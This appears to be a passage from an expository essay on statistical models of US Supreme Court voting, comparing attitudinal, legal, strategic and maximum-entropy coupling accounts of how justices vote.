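Relative predictability fell between the Warren Court of the 1950s and the Rehnquist Court. Justices nominated later were less predictable on average (p = 0.026), with clear exceptions. The last Warren Court, which included Marshall, was the least predictable, at 1.07.

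Courts were also less predictable under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones (p = 0.002). The largest drop in predictability came around John F. Kennedy's election and assassination. But the White House changed party only six times between 1953 and 2004, and successive courts share most of their members. With so few separate periods to compare, the p-value probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

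Another problem is that relative predictability depends heavily on how many of the divided cases are 5–4. For example, the block model might get 77% of votes right in 5–4 cases and 70% in other divided cases on each of two courts, with the other cases split evenly between 6–3 and 7–2. If 5–4 decisions make up 30% of the divided cases on one court and 60% on the other, their relative predictabilities are 1.22 and 1.63. That gap covers most of the range among real justices, even though the model predicts both courts equally well at each margin.

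This effect may not explain the long decline. Giansiracusa and Ricciardi cite a study by Riggs that found 5–4 decisions became significantly more common during the twentieth century. If these decisions also became a larger share of divided cases, relative predictability should have risen. The difference between presidencies is harder to judge without knowing the margins on each court.

### From blocs to attitudes

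Guimerà and Sales-Pardo take high predictability as a sign of stable blocs, and suggest that the blocs reflect attitudes towards the law that the justices held in advance. The shuffling test supports the claim about blocs much better than the claim about attitudes. It shows that the justices did not vote like independent judges with identical views, but several other kinds of court would also fail the test.

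Shared attitudes are enough to produce a bloc. Suppose two justices never speak to each other and each votes for the conservative side 80% of the time. If the petitioner is the conservative party in half of the cases, each justice votes for the petitioner half the time. If their votes were statistically independent, they would agree in 50% of cases, but they agree in 68% (0.8² + 0.2²).

Recurring case types can have a similar effect. If ten cases depend on the same clause of a statute, and five justices read it one way and four the other, the same 5–4 split will appear ten times. The block model will predict that split well, although the justices may disagree only about that clause. An ideal court can't produce this pattern because all of its cases raise new issues.

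Alliances can also change with the subject. Musciotto and colleagues found that Justice Byron White tended to vote with the liberals Marshall and William Brennan in economic cases, but with the conservatives Warren Burger, William Rehnquist and John Marshall Harlan in civil rights and criminal cases. The block model can represent this by putting the two kinds of case in different groups. White's votes seem to reflect stable attitudes, but someone who knew only how conservative he was overall would miss the pattern.

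Guimerà and Sales-Pardo acknowledge that they can't separate similarities between justices from similarities between cases, because a justice's attitudes show only in votes on cases. A court might become less predictable because its cases are less politically charged or have less in common. Lee (2025), in *Collective contributions to polarized voting*, similarly attributes most of the growth in party-line voting in the US Senate to changes in what senators vote on and under which rules.

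The justices may also influence one another. The record shows their final votes. Clark, Montagnes and Spenkuch (2022), in *Politics from the Bench?*, cite evidence from Brennan's private papers that at least one justice changed sides after the first private vote in nearly a fifth of cases. The eight votes used to predict the ninth may therefore already reflect the ninth justice's arguments. *Valence and interactions in judicial voting* reports strong evidence of interaction between justices from 1946 to 2021, and Mindock and Waddell (2019), in *Vote Influence in Group Decision-Making*, found that the dependence between justices' votes shifted abruptly when the Court's party balance changed.

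A voting record alone may not be enough to distinguish these explanations. Lee shows that a model in which people vote independently once the issue is fixed can be mathematically equivalent to one in which they influence each other. Even a regular 5–4 split doesn't require fixed blocs. The model that Lee and colleagues fitted to the Rehnquist Court reproduces the ideological splits, but its couplings (how strongly each pair of justices tends to vote together, after allowing for their own leanings) don't divide the Court into two rigid camps.

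Better evidence that justices hold attitudes in advance comes from outside the voting record. Clark and colleagues use scores of each justice's reputation, based on newspaper editorials written between nomination and confirmation, before the justice had cast any votes on the Court. Justices scored as entirely conservative voted conservatively about 64% of the time, compared with 31% for those scored as entirely liberal. But the scores explain only about 5% of the variation in individual votes, partly because they are crude and the votes are yes-or-no.

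The scores predict votes more strongly when a justice's vote decides the case. This is mostly because close cases are more divisive. But Clark and colleagues also compared each justice's deciding votes with their other votes in close cases, and the gap between the most conservative and most liberal justices was still about six percentage points wider for deciding votes. They interpret this as strategic voting by justices who want to shape precedent. If they are right, the blocs in 5–4 cases reflect both lasting attitudes and the justices' response to a close vote.

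### Why 83% is not a forecasting score

The block model scored 83%, while legal experts and models based on case features both scored below 68%. The majority rule also beat them, at 71%, without using legal knowledge or voting history. Knowing the other eight votes is therefore enough to beat these forecasters, even without a model of blocs.

The significance of an accuracy figure also depends on the mix of cases. On the 55 decisions of the October 2025 term in which all nine justices took part, the majority rule would have got 79% of votes right, because so many of the decisions were unanimous or nearly so. An accuracy of 83% would be a much smaller achievement in that term than on the courts of 1953–2004.

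Without the other eight votes, the block model could use only the justices' general voting records, unless someone added information about the case. The eight votes also usually reveal the winner, since five votes decide a case. The hidden vote can change the result only when the other eight split 4–4, which happens only when the decision is 5–4 and the hidden justice is in the majority.

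## Separating a member's attitudes from the facts of the case

Votes alone can't separate attitudes from case factors, so political scientists have looked for ways to measure one or the other independently. Some score a justice's attitudes from what newspapers wrote before the justice joined the Court. Others record the facts of each case and ignore who the justices are.

### Three accounts of a vote

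In the attitudinal model of the political scientists Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth, each justice weighs the facts of a case against their own ideology and votes for the side they prefer. *Linking Party to Judicial Ideology in American Courts* quotes their summary: "Rehnquist votes the way he does because he is extremely conservative". But a conservative justice who usually sides with the police may still vote against them if a search was outrageous enough. In this model, neither precedent nor calculations about what colleagues will do constrain a justice's vote.

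In the legal account, the facts and the existing law decide the case. Two justices who read the same precedents should vote alike whatever they think of the police, and someone who knows the facts and the law should be able to predict the decision without knowing who the justices are.

On the strategic account, justices also consider the consequences of their votes. Clark and colleagues cite Boucher and Segal's argument that justices sometimes vote against hearing a case because they expect to lose it. The political setting may matter too. *The Supreme Court and Criminal Justice Disputes* (Epstein, Walker and Dixon, 1989) modelled the Court's criminal decisions using its members' generally stable attitudes, its partisan make-up, its policy priorities and the political environment.

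These accounts overlap. Some scholars treat a justice's attitude as a preferred rule about which facts should lead to which result. For example, a liberal and a conservative might both throw out evidence from the most intrusive searches and admit it from the mildest, but disagree about the searches in between. Their votes could then be predicted from the facts in the extreme cases and from their attitudes in the rest.

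### Ideal points

Most measures of a justice's attitudes come from votes. Ideal-point estimation starts by placing the two possible outcomes of case j on a scale from liberal to conservative, with the liberal outcome at Lⱼ and the conservative one at Cⱼ. Justice i has an ideal point θᵢ on the same scale and dislikes each outcome by the square of its distance from that point. The advantage of the conservative outcome is therefore

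(θᵢ − Lⱼ)² − (θᵢ − Cⱼ)² = 2(Cⱼ − Lⱼ) × (θᵢ − (Cⱼ + Lⱼ)/2)

Let bⱼ stand for 2(Cⱼ − Lⱼ), and cⱼ for the midpoint between the two outcomes. If we add a random influence on each vote, with the usual choice of distribution, the probability of a conservative vote is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−bⱼ(θᵢ − cⱼ)))

A justice whose position is exactly at the case's cut point, cⱼ, is equally likely to vote either way. The larger bⱼ is, the more sharply the case divides the justices on either side of that point.

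If b is 2 and the cut point is 0, a justice at 1 votes for the conservative side 88% of the time, and a justice at −1 does so 12% of the time. If the conservative side has a much stronger case and the cut point moves to −3, the first justice votes for it more than 99% of the time and the second 98% of the time, so they nearly always agree even though their attitudes haven't changed.

An ideal-point model includes case factors as well as attitudes, but it combines all the case factors into two numbers, b and c. The analyst estimates these from the votes, together with the ideal points. They don't show whether a cut point is at −3 because the statute was clear, the facts were extreme or the other side's lawyer was poor. The analyst also can't calculate a new case's cut point before the justices vote without some other way to estimate it.

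The scale also has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every ideal point and every cut point leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the votes fix the justices' positions only relative to one another and to the cases. Legalytics' *Measuring the Justices* shows how this affects the current Court, using Martin–Quinn scores, the most widely accepted ideal points for the justices, for the terms that began in 2022 to 2024. Sotomayor was 4.6 units from the Court's median, while Thomas, the most distant conservative, was 2.6. But when Legalytics counted liberal and conservative votes, Alito was the furthest from an even split, at 34 percentage points, and Sotomayor was at 31. According to Legalytics, the model places the three liberals far from the centre because they keep losing to the same six colleagues. If the Court had six liberals and three conservatives, Alito and Thomas would probably look the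 most extreme.

Using ideal points to explain votes is circular because the ideal points are estimated from those votes. If a justice sides with unions in most labour cases because the statutes favour them, the justice will get a liberal ideal point, and an analyst may then attribute the votes to the justice's liberalism. Segal, Epstein and colleagues (1995) note in *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices Revisited* that researchers often measured attitudes through the votes they wanted to predict.

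A good fit doesn't show that the justices' attitudes explain their votes. If nine justices decided their votes by tossing coins, an analyst could put them in any order, choose the best cut point for each case, and still get at least five of the nine votes right in every case, because the cut point can put all nine on the majority's side.

Forecasting is different. A score calculated from a justice's earlier votes can fairly predict later ones, whatever the reason for the pattern.

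### Scores fixed before appointment

*Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices* (Segal and Cover, 1989) avoided the circularity by scoring editorials from two liberal and two conservative newspapers, the same editorials that Clark and colleagues later used. Each justice's score is the share of paragraphs describing the nominee as liberal minus the share describing the nominee as conservative, so it runs from −1 to 1.

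Segal (2017), in *All Relationships Dissipate Except This*, lists how strongly the scores correlate with the ideological direction of each justice's voting record:

| Justices | Votes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 18, from Warren to Kennedy | Civil liberties, 1953–1988 | 0.80 |
| 31, from Black to Thomas | Civil liberties, 1946–1992 | 0.69 |
| From Warren to Ginsburg | Civil liberties, 1953–1999 | 0.76 |
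| 8 members of the Roberts Court | All votes | 0.94 |

These are very high. One survey of psychology that Segal cites put the typical correlation between attitudes and behaviour at about 0.3.

The legal scholar Howard Gillman objected that Segal and Spaeth had tested the scores on civil liberties cases, where the scores would work best. He wanted the correlation for a random sample of all the Court's decisions. Segal and Spaeth used nearly all of the decisions, and the correlation fell only from 0.758 to 0.757, which is a good answer to his objection about case selection.

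The scores are much less successful for justices appointed by Franklin Roosevelt and Harry Truman. For them, Segal and colleagues found correlations of 0.47 in civil liberties cases and 0.31 in economic ones, compared with 0.80 and 0.61 for later appointees. The two biggest misses in civil liberties were Robert Jackson and William Douglas:

| Justice | Editorial score | Predicted liberal votes | Actual liberal votes |
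|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson | 1.00 | 66% | 40% |
| Douglas | 0.46 | 54% | 88% |

Without these two, the correlation rises from 0.47 to 0.72, although dropping the worst predictions always raises a correlation. Jackson's perfect liberal score came largely from two editorial statements about his loyalty to the New Deal, which is thin evidence about how he would treat a criminal defendant. Thurgood Marshall's score came from only two editorials, while Clarence Thomas's came from 47. Errors in the scores should weaken the correlation, so attitudes may have mattered more in the earlier period than 0.47 suggests.

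In *Measuring political preferences*, Epstein and Mershon tested how well the scores worked in uses their inventors hadn't planned. According to Segal, they found that the scores worked quite well for civil liberties votes from 1969 to 1985, but poorly or unevenly in other periods.

The 0.94 correlation for the Roberts Court, by contrast, looks almost too high to be true. Segal suggests several reasons, including presidents choosing nominees more carefully and newspapers writing more about them. But the correlation covers only eight justices, most of whom fall into two distinct groups, so placing each justice in the right group is enough to produce a high figure.

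The scores explain only about 5% of the variation in individual votes in Clark and colleagues' data. All these correlations are much higher because they compare averages over a justice's whole record. Suppose a vote is equally likely to come from the most conservative or the most liberal kind of justice. As we saw, they vote conservatively about 64% and 31% of the time. Before we learn which kind cast the vote, our uncertainty about it is almost exactly one bit, and our best guess is right just over half the time. Afterwards, the uncertainty is 0.92 bits, and our best guess is right about two-thirds of the time.

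These numbers would be the same even if the correlation between scores and voting records were perfect. We can use editorials to predict accurately how often a justice will vote conservatively, but they are of little help in predicting in which cases.

The gap is wider on the current Court. Legalytics' counts imply that Alito voted conservatively about 84% of the time and Sotomayor about 19%. Someone who knew only which of the two was voting would have 0.67 bits of uncertainty about the direction of the vote, and their best guess would be right 83% of the time. These figures are calculated from the votes themselves, so they measure how far apart the two justices were but don't show that ideology was the cause.

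Whether a vote counts as liberal or conservative is also partly a matter of judgment. Judge Richard Posner reviewed 110 cases from the Supreme Court Database, the standard source for these studies, and agreed with its labels 75% of the time. When Clark and colleagues switched to a coding scheme that corrects most of the disagreements, their results hardly changed.

### What the facts predict

To test the legal account, researchers choose one area of law, record the facts that doctrine treats as relevant, and measure how well those facts predict who wins. *Predicting Supreme Court Cases Probabilistically* (Segal, 1984) did this for search-and-seizure cases from 1962 to 1981, a body of decisions that scholars overwhelmingly considered a mess. Segal modelled the outcome using the justification for the search, how intrusive it was and a few mitigating circumstances. According to *U.S. Supreme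 Court Decisions in Fourth Amendment Cases (1961–2009)*, he concluded that the decisions were much more orderly than people had believed.

Models like Segal's give each fact a weight and add up the weights. A full search, for example, makes a ruling of "unreasonable" more likely, and a warrant makes it less likely. Legal rules often don't work that way. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a public official suing for defamation must show both that the statement was false and that the defendant acted with actual malice, so the official loses without proof of malice, however false the statement was.

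In *The Statistical Analysis of Judicial Decisions and Legal Rules with Classification Trees*, Kastellec simulated 300 libel cases under a rule of this kind, with some error in the measured facts. An additive model classified 82% of the cases correctly. A classification tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, classified 86% correctly and came much closer to the true rule.

Kastellec then built a tree for the Court's 65 search-and-seizure decisions from the 1962 to 1972 terms. It sorts them like this:

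1. If the search was only partial, predict "reasonable". This was right in 8 of 9 cases.
2. If it was a full search of a business, predict "unreasonable". This was right in 8 of 9.
3. If it was a full search of a home or a person, predict "unreasonable". This was right in 21 of 31.
4. For any other full search, predict "reasonable". This was right in 10 of 16.

The tree classifies 47 of the 65 cases (72%) correctly, with no information about who the justices were. Always predicting "unreasonable" would be correct in 55% of them. Kastellec chose the questions to suit these cases, so the tree would probably do worse on new ones.

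The tree's 72% is the share of cases whose winner it gets right, while the two-thirds from attitude scores is a share of votes, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Each beats its own baseline by a modest but useful amount. *On the Nature of Supreme Court Decision Making* (George and Epstein, 1992) compared a legal model with one based on political and social factors, using death-penalty cases since 1972, and found that both performed quite satisfactorily.

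A facts model can also be circular. Kastellec leaves out one of Segal's variables, whether the lower court found probable cause for the search, because that is a judge's conclusion, not a fact of the case. If conservative judges are quicker to find probable cause, then in a model that includes this variable, some of the effect of their attitudes will appear as an effect of the law.

The bigger difficulty is that when Kastellec looked only at cases decided after 1985, Segal's model was no longer statistically significant, and a classification tree showed no structure either. Kastellec suggests that the model may have become outdated as the Court grew more conservative in this area. That would make sense if justices differ in how much weight they give each fact. A facts model estimated from one set of justices' decisions describes the law as those justices applied it, so its weights already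 reflect their attitudes.

### Hard cases

The Court's choice of cases affects both kinds of test. Suppose a hundred searches are spread evenly along a scale of intrusiveness from 0 to 10. A liberal justice throws out the evidence when a search scores above 4, and a conservative justice when it scores above 6. If the Court heard all hundred cases, the two would agree in 80, and anyone who knew the facts could predict those votes without knowing the justices' politics.

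Now suppose the Court takes only the 20 cases with intrusiveness between 4 and 6. Both justices follow the same rules as before, but they disagree in every case. Their attitudes are now enough to predict every vote, and knowing the level of intrusiveness doesn't help.

The real docket is less extreme than this, since the justices are unanimous in about 40% of cases. But they accept fewer than 2% of petitions, and lower courts can resolve most disputes that the law clearly settles. Clark and colleagues note that the remaining cases tend to leave a lot of room for interpretation. A study of argued cases will therefore probably overstate how much attitudes matter to judging in general, although it may be right about the cases the Court hears.

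Selection starts before the petitions arrive, because the losing party has to decide whether to appeal. Songer, Cameron and Segal study that decision in *An Empirical Test of the Rational-Actor Theory of Litigation*, using search-and-seizure cases from the federal courts of appeals. These courts also offer a better test of the legal account because, as Kastellec points out, most of their cases are less difficult or unusual than those the Supreme Court hears.

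### Attitudes that vary by subject

Giving each justice a single ideal point implies that the justices line up in the same order in every case. *The Supreme Court's Many Median Justices* (Lauderdale and Clark, 2012) gives a counterexample. Between October 1967 and May 1969, the Court decided 175 cases with at least one dissent. Hugo Black was the justice furthest to the right in the 91 cases that concerned criminal procedure or civil rights, but third from the left in the other 84.

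Black's record would look erratic to someone who knew only his average position. In *Katz v. United States*, which extended protection against searches to electronic eavesdropping, he alone dissented, arguing for a narrow reading of the constitutional right. Although unusual for a liberal, the dissent was consistent with his known lack of sympathy for convicted criminals.

To see how common this is, Lauderdale and Clark estimated a separate order of the justices for each of 4,186 divided decisions from 1953 to 2006. They estimated each order from the votes in other cases and gave more weight to similar ones. The weight of another case was

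α^I × β^C × τ^T

Here I is 0 if the two cases raise the same issue, 1 if they are only in the same broad area of law, and 2 if they are in different areas. C is the fewest citation links connecting the two cases, and T is the number of years between them. The best values for α, β and τ were 0.30, 0.18 and 0.75. A case on the same issue, one citation away and decided in the same year, gets a weight of 0.18. A case in a different area of law, three citations away and five years apart, gets about 0.0001.

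Each case then divides the order at whichever point fits best. These are the results:

| What the order of the justices can vary with | Votes on the wrong side | Votes on the right side |
|---|---|---|
| Membership only | 3,148 | 91.3% |
| Time | 2,944 | 91.9% |
| Citation links | 2,833 | 92.2% |
| Issue | 2,792 | 92.3% |
| All three | 2,534 | 93.0% |

Guessing that everyone joins the majority would get 70% of votes right. When Lauderdale and Clark attached the information about issues, citations and dates to the wrong cases, it no longer reduced the errors, so the improvement doesn't come merely from a more flexible model. But like the figure for Voteview's single line, the 93% doesn't measure how well the model forecasts votes.

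One fixed order of the justices accounts for most of the votes. Letting the order vary removes about a fifth of the remaining errors and greatly changes which justice is in the middle. Under a fixed order, one justice at a time was the median, sometimes for years, but when the order could vary, every justice in the data was the median in at least one case. In the 1990s and early 2000s, Sandra Day O'Connor was especially likely to be the median in cases on privacy, criminal procedure and civil rights, while Anthony Kennedy was most often the median in economic and tax cases, so a lawyer who aimed every argument at a single swing justice would often have picked the wrong one.

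### Attitudes that change over time

The largest study of drift, *The dynamics of ideology drift among U.S. Supreme Court justices* (Zhou and Müller, 2022), covers 113 justices since 1791. Zhou and Müller smoothed each justice's share of conservative votes over time, using cases within about a year of each date, and then looked for the patterns that best distinguish one career from another.

The main pattern, a steady lean to one side that becomes slightly stronger with time, accounts for 91% of the variation. The next, a swing away from the justice's starting position after about ten years followed by a partial return after twenty, accounts for 6.3%. Felix Frankfurter, one of the clearest examples of a large change, started out fairly liberal and moved sharply to the right after ten years. The party of the appointing president was strongly related to a justice's lean but not significantly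 related to the swing.

Zhou and Müller's 91% figure is compatible with the finding that attitude scores explain only 5% of the variation in votes, because they had already averaged away most of the differences between individual cases. The figure means that careers differ mainly in their overall lean, but there may still be a lot of unexplained variation from one case to the next.

A change in a justice's share of conservative votes may not reflect a change in attitude either. The justice at 1 in the ideal-point example votes conservatively 88% of the time when the cut point is 0. If a friendlier Court encourages conservative lawyers to bring bolder claims, and the typical cut point moves to 1, the same justice will vote conservatively only 50% of the time. The justice will appear to have moved left, even though their ideal point is still 1.

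To deal with this, Martin–Quinn scores rely on the assumption that the mix of cases stays roughly stable over the long run. Lauderdale and Clark doubt this assumption because it leads to strange results. The scores place the Court's median further to the right in the term that began in October 1972 than in any other between 1937 and 2009. In that term, the Court established a right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade*, by seven votes to two.

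Their own method avoids the assumption by using only the order of the justices, so it detects drift only when one justice passes another. The three largest shifts were those of Black late in his career, Harry Blackmun early in his, and Byron White over his whole time on the Court. Even when the order changes, the votes can't show who moved. The estimates fit equally well whether Blackmun moved left past several colleagues or they moved right past him. Martin–Quinn scores show no comparable shift for White, so the two methods give different answers about whether he moved at all.

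### When one vote decides the case

If justices simply voted for the side they preferred, it shouldn't matter to them whether their vote decided the case. Clark and colleagues tested this on 76,252 votes cast since 1946. They call a vote pivotal if changing it would change the winner. In a 5–4 decision, only the five majority votes are pivotal. The justices see one another's positions before the decision is final, so they know which votes are pivotal and can still switch.

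In the raw data, the most conservative and most liberal justices, as judged by the editorials, differ in how often they cast conservative votes by about 30 percentage points when the vote isn't pivotal and by more than 57 points when it is.

Most of that increase reflects how divisive close cases are. It shrinks to the six-point gap reported earlier when Clark and colleagues compare each justice's votes only among close cases in the same area of law and the same period of unchanged membership. The standard error is three points, so the effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

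In 5–4 cases, the comparison sets a justice's winning votes against their dissents, and those could differ for reasons unrelated to strategy. As a check, Clark and colleagues pretended that overturning a lower court required a two-thirds majority. Votes that would have been pivotal under this imaginary rule showed no such effect (an estimate of −2 points, with a standard error of 3). If winning votes were generally more ideological than dissents, an effect should have appeared here too.

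They also separated the power to decide a case from the power to set a precedent. An opinion clearly binds lower courts only if a majority of the participating justices sign it. Sometimes five justices agree on the winner but only four of them accept the reasoning, so a sixth justice could supply the fifth signature the opinion needs. The data contain 3,680 votes that were pivotal only for the precedent and 870 that were pivotal only for the result.

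When Clark and colleagues estimated the two effects together, attitudes mattered nine points more when a precedent was at stake, but no more when only the result was. The finding about results is less secure because it depends on far fewer votes. Justices were also about seven percentage points less likely to write separately to reject the majority's reasoning if doing so would have left the opinion without a majority.

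Posner and others have a simpler explanation, that justices use ideology as a tiebreaker when the law is unclear. Clark and colleagues found no evidence that this accounts for the difference between pivotal and other votes. They propose instead that justices care both about applying the law as they read it and about what the law will be.

Their model puts each search on a scale of intrusiveness from 0 to 1. Existing precedent permits searches below Q. A justice would like the limit to be at J, and reads the current law as drawing it at q, somewhere between Q and J. If the vote isn't pivotal, the justice sides with the police when intrusiveness is below q. If the vote is pivotal and the justice cares enough about precedent, the limit becomes

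γ(2J − Q) + (1 − γ)q

where γ is the weight the justice puts on shaping the law. Suppose Q is 0.50, J is 0.60, q is 0.52 and γ is one half. The justice's limit is 0.52 for an ordinary vote and 0.61 for a pivotal one. In a case at 0.55, the justice will vote against the police if the outcome is already settled, because that is what the law seems to require. With the deciding vote, the same justice will side with the police and move the precedent closer to 0.60.

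The justice's attitudes and the facts are the same in both situations. An analyst who saw the justice vote differently in two nearly identical cases could easily mistake the difference for occasion noise.

The pattern doesn't seem to be limited to judges. Clark and colleagues built their model on earlier work by Spenkuch and colleagues, who argue that US senators also weigh voting for what they prefer against the effect their vote will have. The resemblance is only partial, because party loyalty and pressure from voters give senators other reasons to change their votes. Attitudes are easier to measure in Congress than on the Court. As Lauderdale and Clark explain, a large legislature can divide in far more ways, which gives more information about how far apart its members are. Enough members also stay from year to year to provide a fairly steady scale, whereas a single appointment to a court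 of nine can shift the whole distribution.

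## Separating shared attitudes from influence within the group

Two justices who always vote together may share attitudes, respond to the same facts or influence each other. Their rate of agreement can't show which. Suppose two justices each side with the petitioner half the time and agree in 80% of cases. Any of these explanations would fit:

- Both lean conservative. Each independently votes for the conservative party 89% of the time, and that party is the petitioner in half of the cases.
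- Neither has a leaning. The petitioner has the better legal argument half the time, and each justice independently recognises the better argument 89% of the time.
- The second justice copies the first in 60% of cases and tosses a coin in the rest.

In each of the three pairs, both members vote for the petitioner in 40% of cases, both vote for the respondent in 40%, and they split in the other 20%. Knowing one member's vote lowers the uncertainty about the other's from 1 bit to 0.72 bits.

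Coding the votes as liberal or conservative would probably identify the first pair, since the other two pairs need not lean either way. To tell the second pair from the third, an analyst needs something that affects one justice's vote without directly affecting the other's.

### Maximum-entropy models

Nine justices form 36 pairs, and their agreement rates taken together contain more information than any single rate. A maximum-entropy model is the probability distribution with the highest entropy, and so the least structure, among those that reproduce chosen features of the data. Lee and colleagues chose the 36 agreement rates as those features. Many distributions over the 512 possible combinations of votes have the same rates, but all except the maximum-entropy one contain some pattern that the rates don't require.

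Let sᵢ be +1 if justice i votes yes and −1 if the justice votes no, so that sᵢsⱼ is +1 when justices i and j agree and −1 when they don't. Maximising the entropy gives

P(s₁, …, s₉) = (1/Z) exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ)

where the sum runs over all pairs and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Jᵢⱼ is the coupling between justices i and j, and a computer adjusts the couplings until the model's agreement rates match the real ones. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, with each s standing for an atom that points up or down.

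With two justices, the odds of agreement are e^(2J) to 1. Agreement in 80% of cases means odds of 4 to 1, so J is ½ ln 4, or 0.69. The model gives each way of agreeing a probability of 40% and each way of splitting 10%, for an entropy of 1.72 bits. A pair that voted yes together in 80% of cases and never voted no together would have the same agreement rate but an entropy of only 0.92 bits, because it favors yes, which the agreement rate doesn't measure.

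All three pairs at the start of this section have a coupling of 0.69, although only one justice in the six copies anyone.

Adding a third justice shows how couplings differ from agreement rates. Suppose A and C each agree with B in 80% of cases. If nothing else connects A and C, they will agree with each other in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). If they agree in only 64%, the coupling between them is −0.24, even though they agree in most cases. A negative coupling means that two justices agree less often than expected from their links with the others.

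### Couplings on the Rehnquist Court

Lee and colleagues fitted the model to 895 votes of the second Rehnquist Court. Every pair of justices agreed more often than not, but some couplings were negative. With the other votes held fixed, a yes from Antonin Scalia multiplied the probability of a yes from John Paul Stevens by about 0.7. A yes from Clarence Thomas multiplied it by about 1.1, which is odd because Scalia and Thomas had very similar voting records. But the coupling between Thomas and Stevens is only about 0.1, and the standard errors range from 0.07 to 0.2, so it may well be zero.

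The model predicts how all nine justices vote together much better than it estimates individual couplings. Using only the 36 pairwise agreement rates, it reproduced the share of cases decided by each margin, from 5–4 to 9–0, to within about 10%. If the nine justices voted by tossing coins, their votes would have 9 bits of entropy, while the real Court's had about 5. Across the 18 periods of unchanged membership that Lee and colleagues studied, the model accounted for about 95% of this difference, or at least 83% on their most cautious calculation. Agreement between pairs therefore explains most of the structure in the votes, and patterns that exist only among three or more justices add little.

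Lee and colleagues then tested whether ideology could explain the couplings. They recoded the votes as liberal or conservative and gave each justice a leaning. If the justices had agreed only because of these leanings, the couplings should have fallen to zero. The couplings barely changed, and their old and new values had a correlation of 0.98.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the shared-attitudes explanation, in which each justice has a fixed chance of voting conservatively in every case, but much weaker evidence of influence. Lee and colleagues compare the problem to recording from nerve cells in the eye or ear. Two cells that respond to the same stimulus will seem connected until the experimenter holds the stimulus fixed. Labelling votes as conservative doesn't hold the case fixed, because the strength of the conservative side's argument still varies from case to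 case.

### A court of 36 justices

*Strong consensus on US Supreme Court spans a century* (Lee, 2018) used the same method to estimate how justices from different eras would have voted together. The data were 8,737 votes by the 36 justices who served between 1946 and 2016. Most pairs never sat together, but many had colleagues in common. The model sets the coupling to zero for any pair with no shared cases and predicts their agreement through the justices who connect them.

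On this imaginary court, all 36 justices agree in 10% of cases. Real courts of nine were unanimous in about 36% of cases. If each justice broke from unanimity independently at the rate implied by that 36%, a court of 36 would be unanimous in only about 1.5% of cases. In groups of more than 20, the chance of unanimity falls by a factor of 2.7 for every 43 justices added, about a century's worth of appointments. The model predicts that only a few pairs, such as Thurgood Marshall and Thomas, would agree in fewer than half of cases.

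These predictions can't be tested on the real justices, since Marshall retired before Thomas joined. The model also assumes that two justices would agree at the same rate with different cases and colleagues. If every era's docket contained many one-sided cases, the model's links between successive justices would produce agreement across the century even if no justice influenced another. Lee says explicitly that the couplings do not imply causal interaction.

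### Adding a common pull

Lee and George Cantwell went further in *Valence and interactions in judicial voting* (2024) by including the strength of the case as well as leanings and couplings. Their model has three parts:

1. A common pull, H, moves all nine justices towards one side. It represents the facts and law that they share.
2. Each justice has a personal leaning, hᵢ, which works with the pull in half of the cases and against it in the other half.
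3. The couplings, Jᵢⱼ, make particular pairs more or less likely to vote together.

If +1 is the side the pull favours and the leanings work with it, the probability of a full vote is

P(s) = (1/Z) exp(Σ (H + hᵢ) sᵢ + (1/9) Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ)

When the leanings oppose the pull, H − hᵢ replaces H + hᵢ. The researchers don't label which case applies, so the model averages over both, and over which party the pull favours.

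With the couplings set to zero, only the first two parts of the model affect the votes. If H is 0.8, a justice with a leaning of 1.2 votes for the side favoured by the pull 98% of the time when the leaning and the pull are in the same direction, and 31% of the time when they are opposed. A justice with no leaning votes for that side 83% of the time in both kinds of case. The two justices therefore agree in 82% of cases when the first justice's leaning matches the pull and 37% when it opposes it, so the model produces both consensus and division without any influence between justices.

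Lee and Cantwell compared three versions of the model using log evidence. This is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actual votes, averaged over all the parameter values that the researchers allowed in advance. A model with many parameters can fit almost anything, but it spreads its probability over many possible records, so it scores well only if the extra parameters are worth having. Higher (less negative) is better:

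| Model | Rehnquist Court, 922 votes | Roberts Court, 114 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Pull and leanings only | −3,481 | −484 |
| Couplings only | −3,355 | −459 |
| All three | −3,304 | −441 |

The full model makes the Rehnquist Court's voting record about 10²² times more probable than the couplings-only model does, a difference of 51 in natural log probability. For the Roberts Court data, from 2020 and 2021, the difference is 18, a factor of about 80 million. The full model also did better in every other period since 1946 with at least a hundred votes.

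The gain looks much smaller per case. Dividing the Rehnquist Court figures by the number of cases and converting to bits gives 5.45 bits for the pull and leanings, 5.25 for the couplings and 5.17 for all three. Nine justices voting by coin toss would give 9 bits. Either the leanings or the couplings alone can therefore describe most of the structure, which is why shared attitudes are so hard to tell from influence. The couplings clearly add something, but only about 0.3 bits per case beyond the other ten numbers (one pull and nine leanings).

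To check the method, Lee and Cantwell generated 100 artificial sets of 500 votes from each of the three models and tested whether the true model had the highest log evidence. It did every time for the two simpler models and 71 times for the full model. In the other 29 sets, a simpler model had the highest log evidence. The method is therefore unlikely to add couplings when one of the simpler models is true. But the test included only these three models, so it can't show how the method performs on votes produced by a different process.

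### Kennedy's two leanings

The inferred leanings change when the model includes couplings. Without them, the justices' leanings broadly follow the usual liberal-to-conservative order. In the full model, Anthony Kennedy's leaning is much more liberal than his expected votes, which are almost the same as Sandra Day O'Connor's. David Souter's leaning also becomes more liberal than his votes, while William Rehnquist, Scalia and Thomas have almost identical leanings despite their different voting records.

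In a simplified example, a justice votes conservatively 73% of the time in cases with no common pull. Without couplings, this record requires a leaning of 0.5. If couplings with conservative colleagues contribute 0.7, the leaning must be −0.2 to produce the same record. Without those colleagues, the justice would vote conservatively only 40% of the time.

If the couplings represent influence, then scores that ignore it, such as ideal points, could be seriously wrong about how Kennedy would vote on a different court. If the couplings represent something else, the liberal leaning may be an artefact. Lee and Cantwell note that different parameter values can fit the votes about equally well, and that the result may depend on which values the researchers considered plausible beforehand.

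The same doubt applies to the estimates of the couplings' effects. Setting the couplings to zero raises Stevens's chance of dissenting from an otherwise unanimous Court from 14% to 24%. When the leanings act in the same direction as the pull, the couplings raise the share of unanimous decisions from 48% to 83%. These figures compare the fitted model with and without its couplings. The model without couplings describes a Court whose members never influence one another only if the couplings measure influence.

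### Hidden case factors

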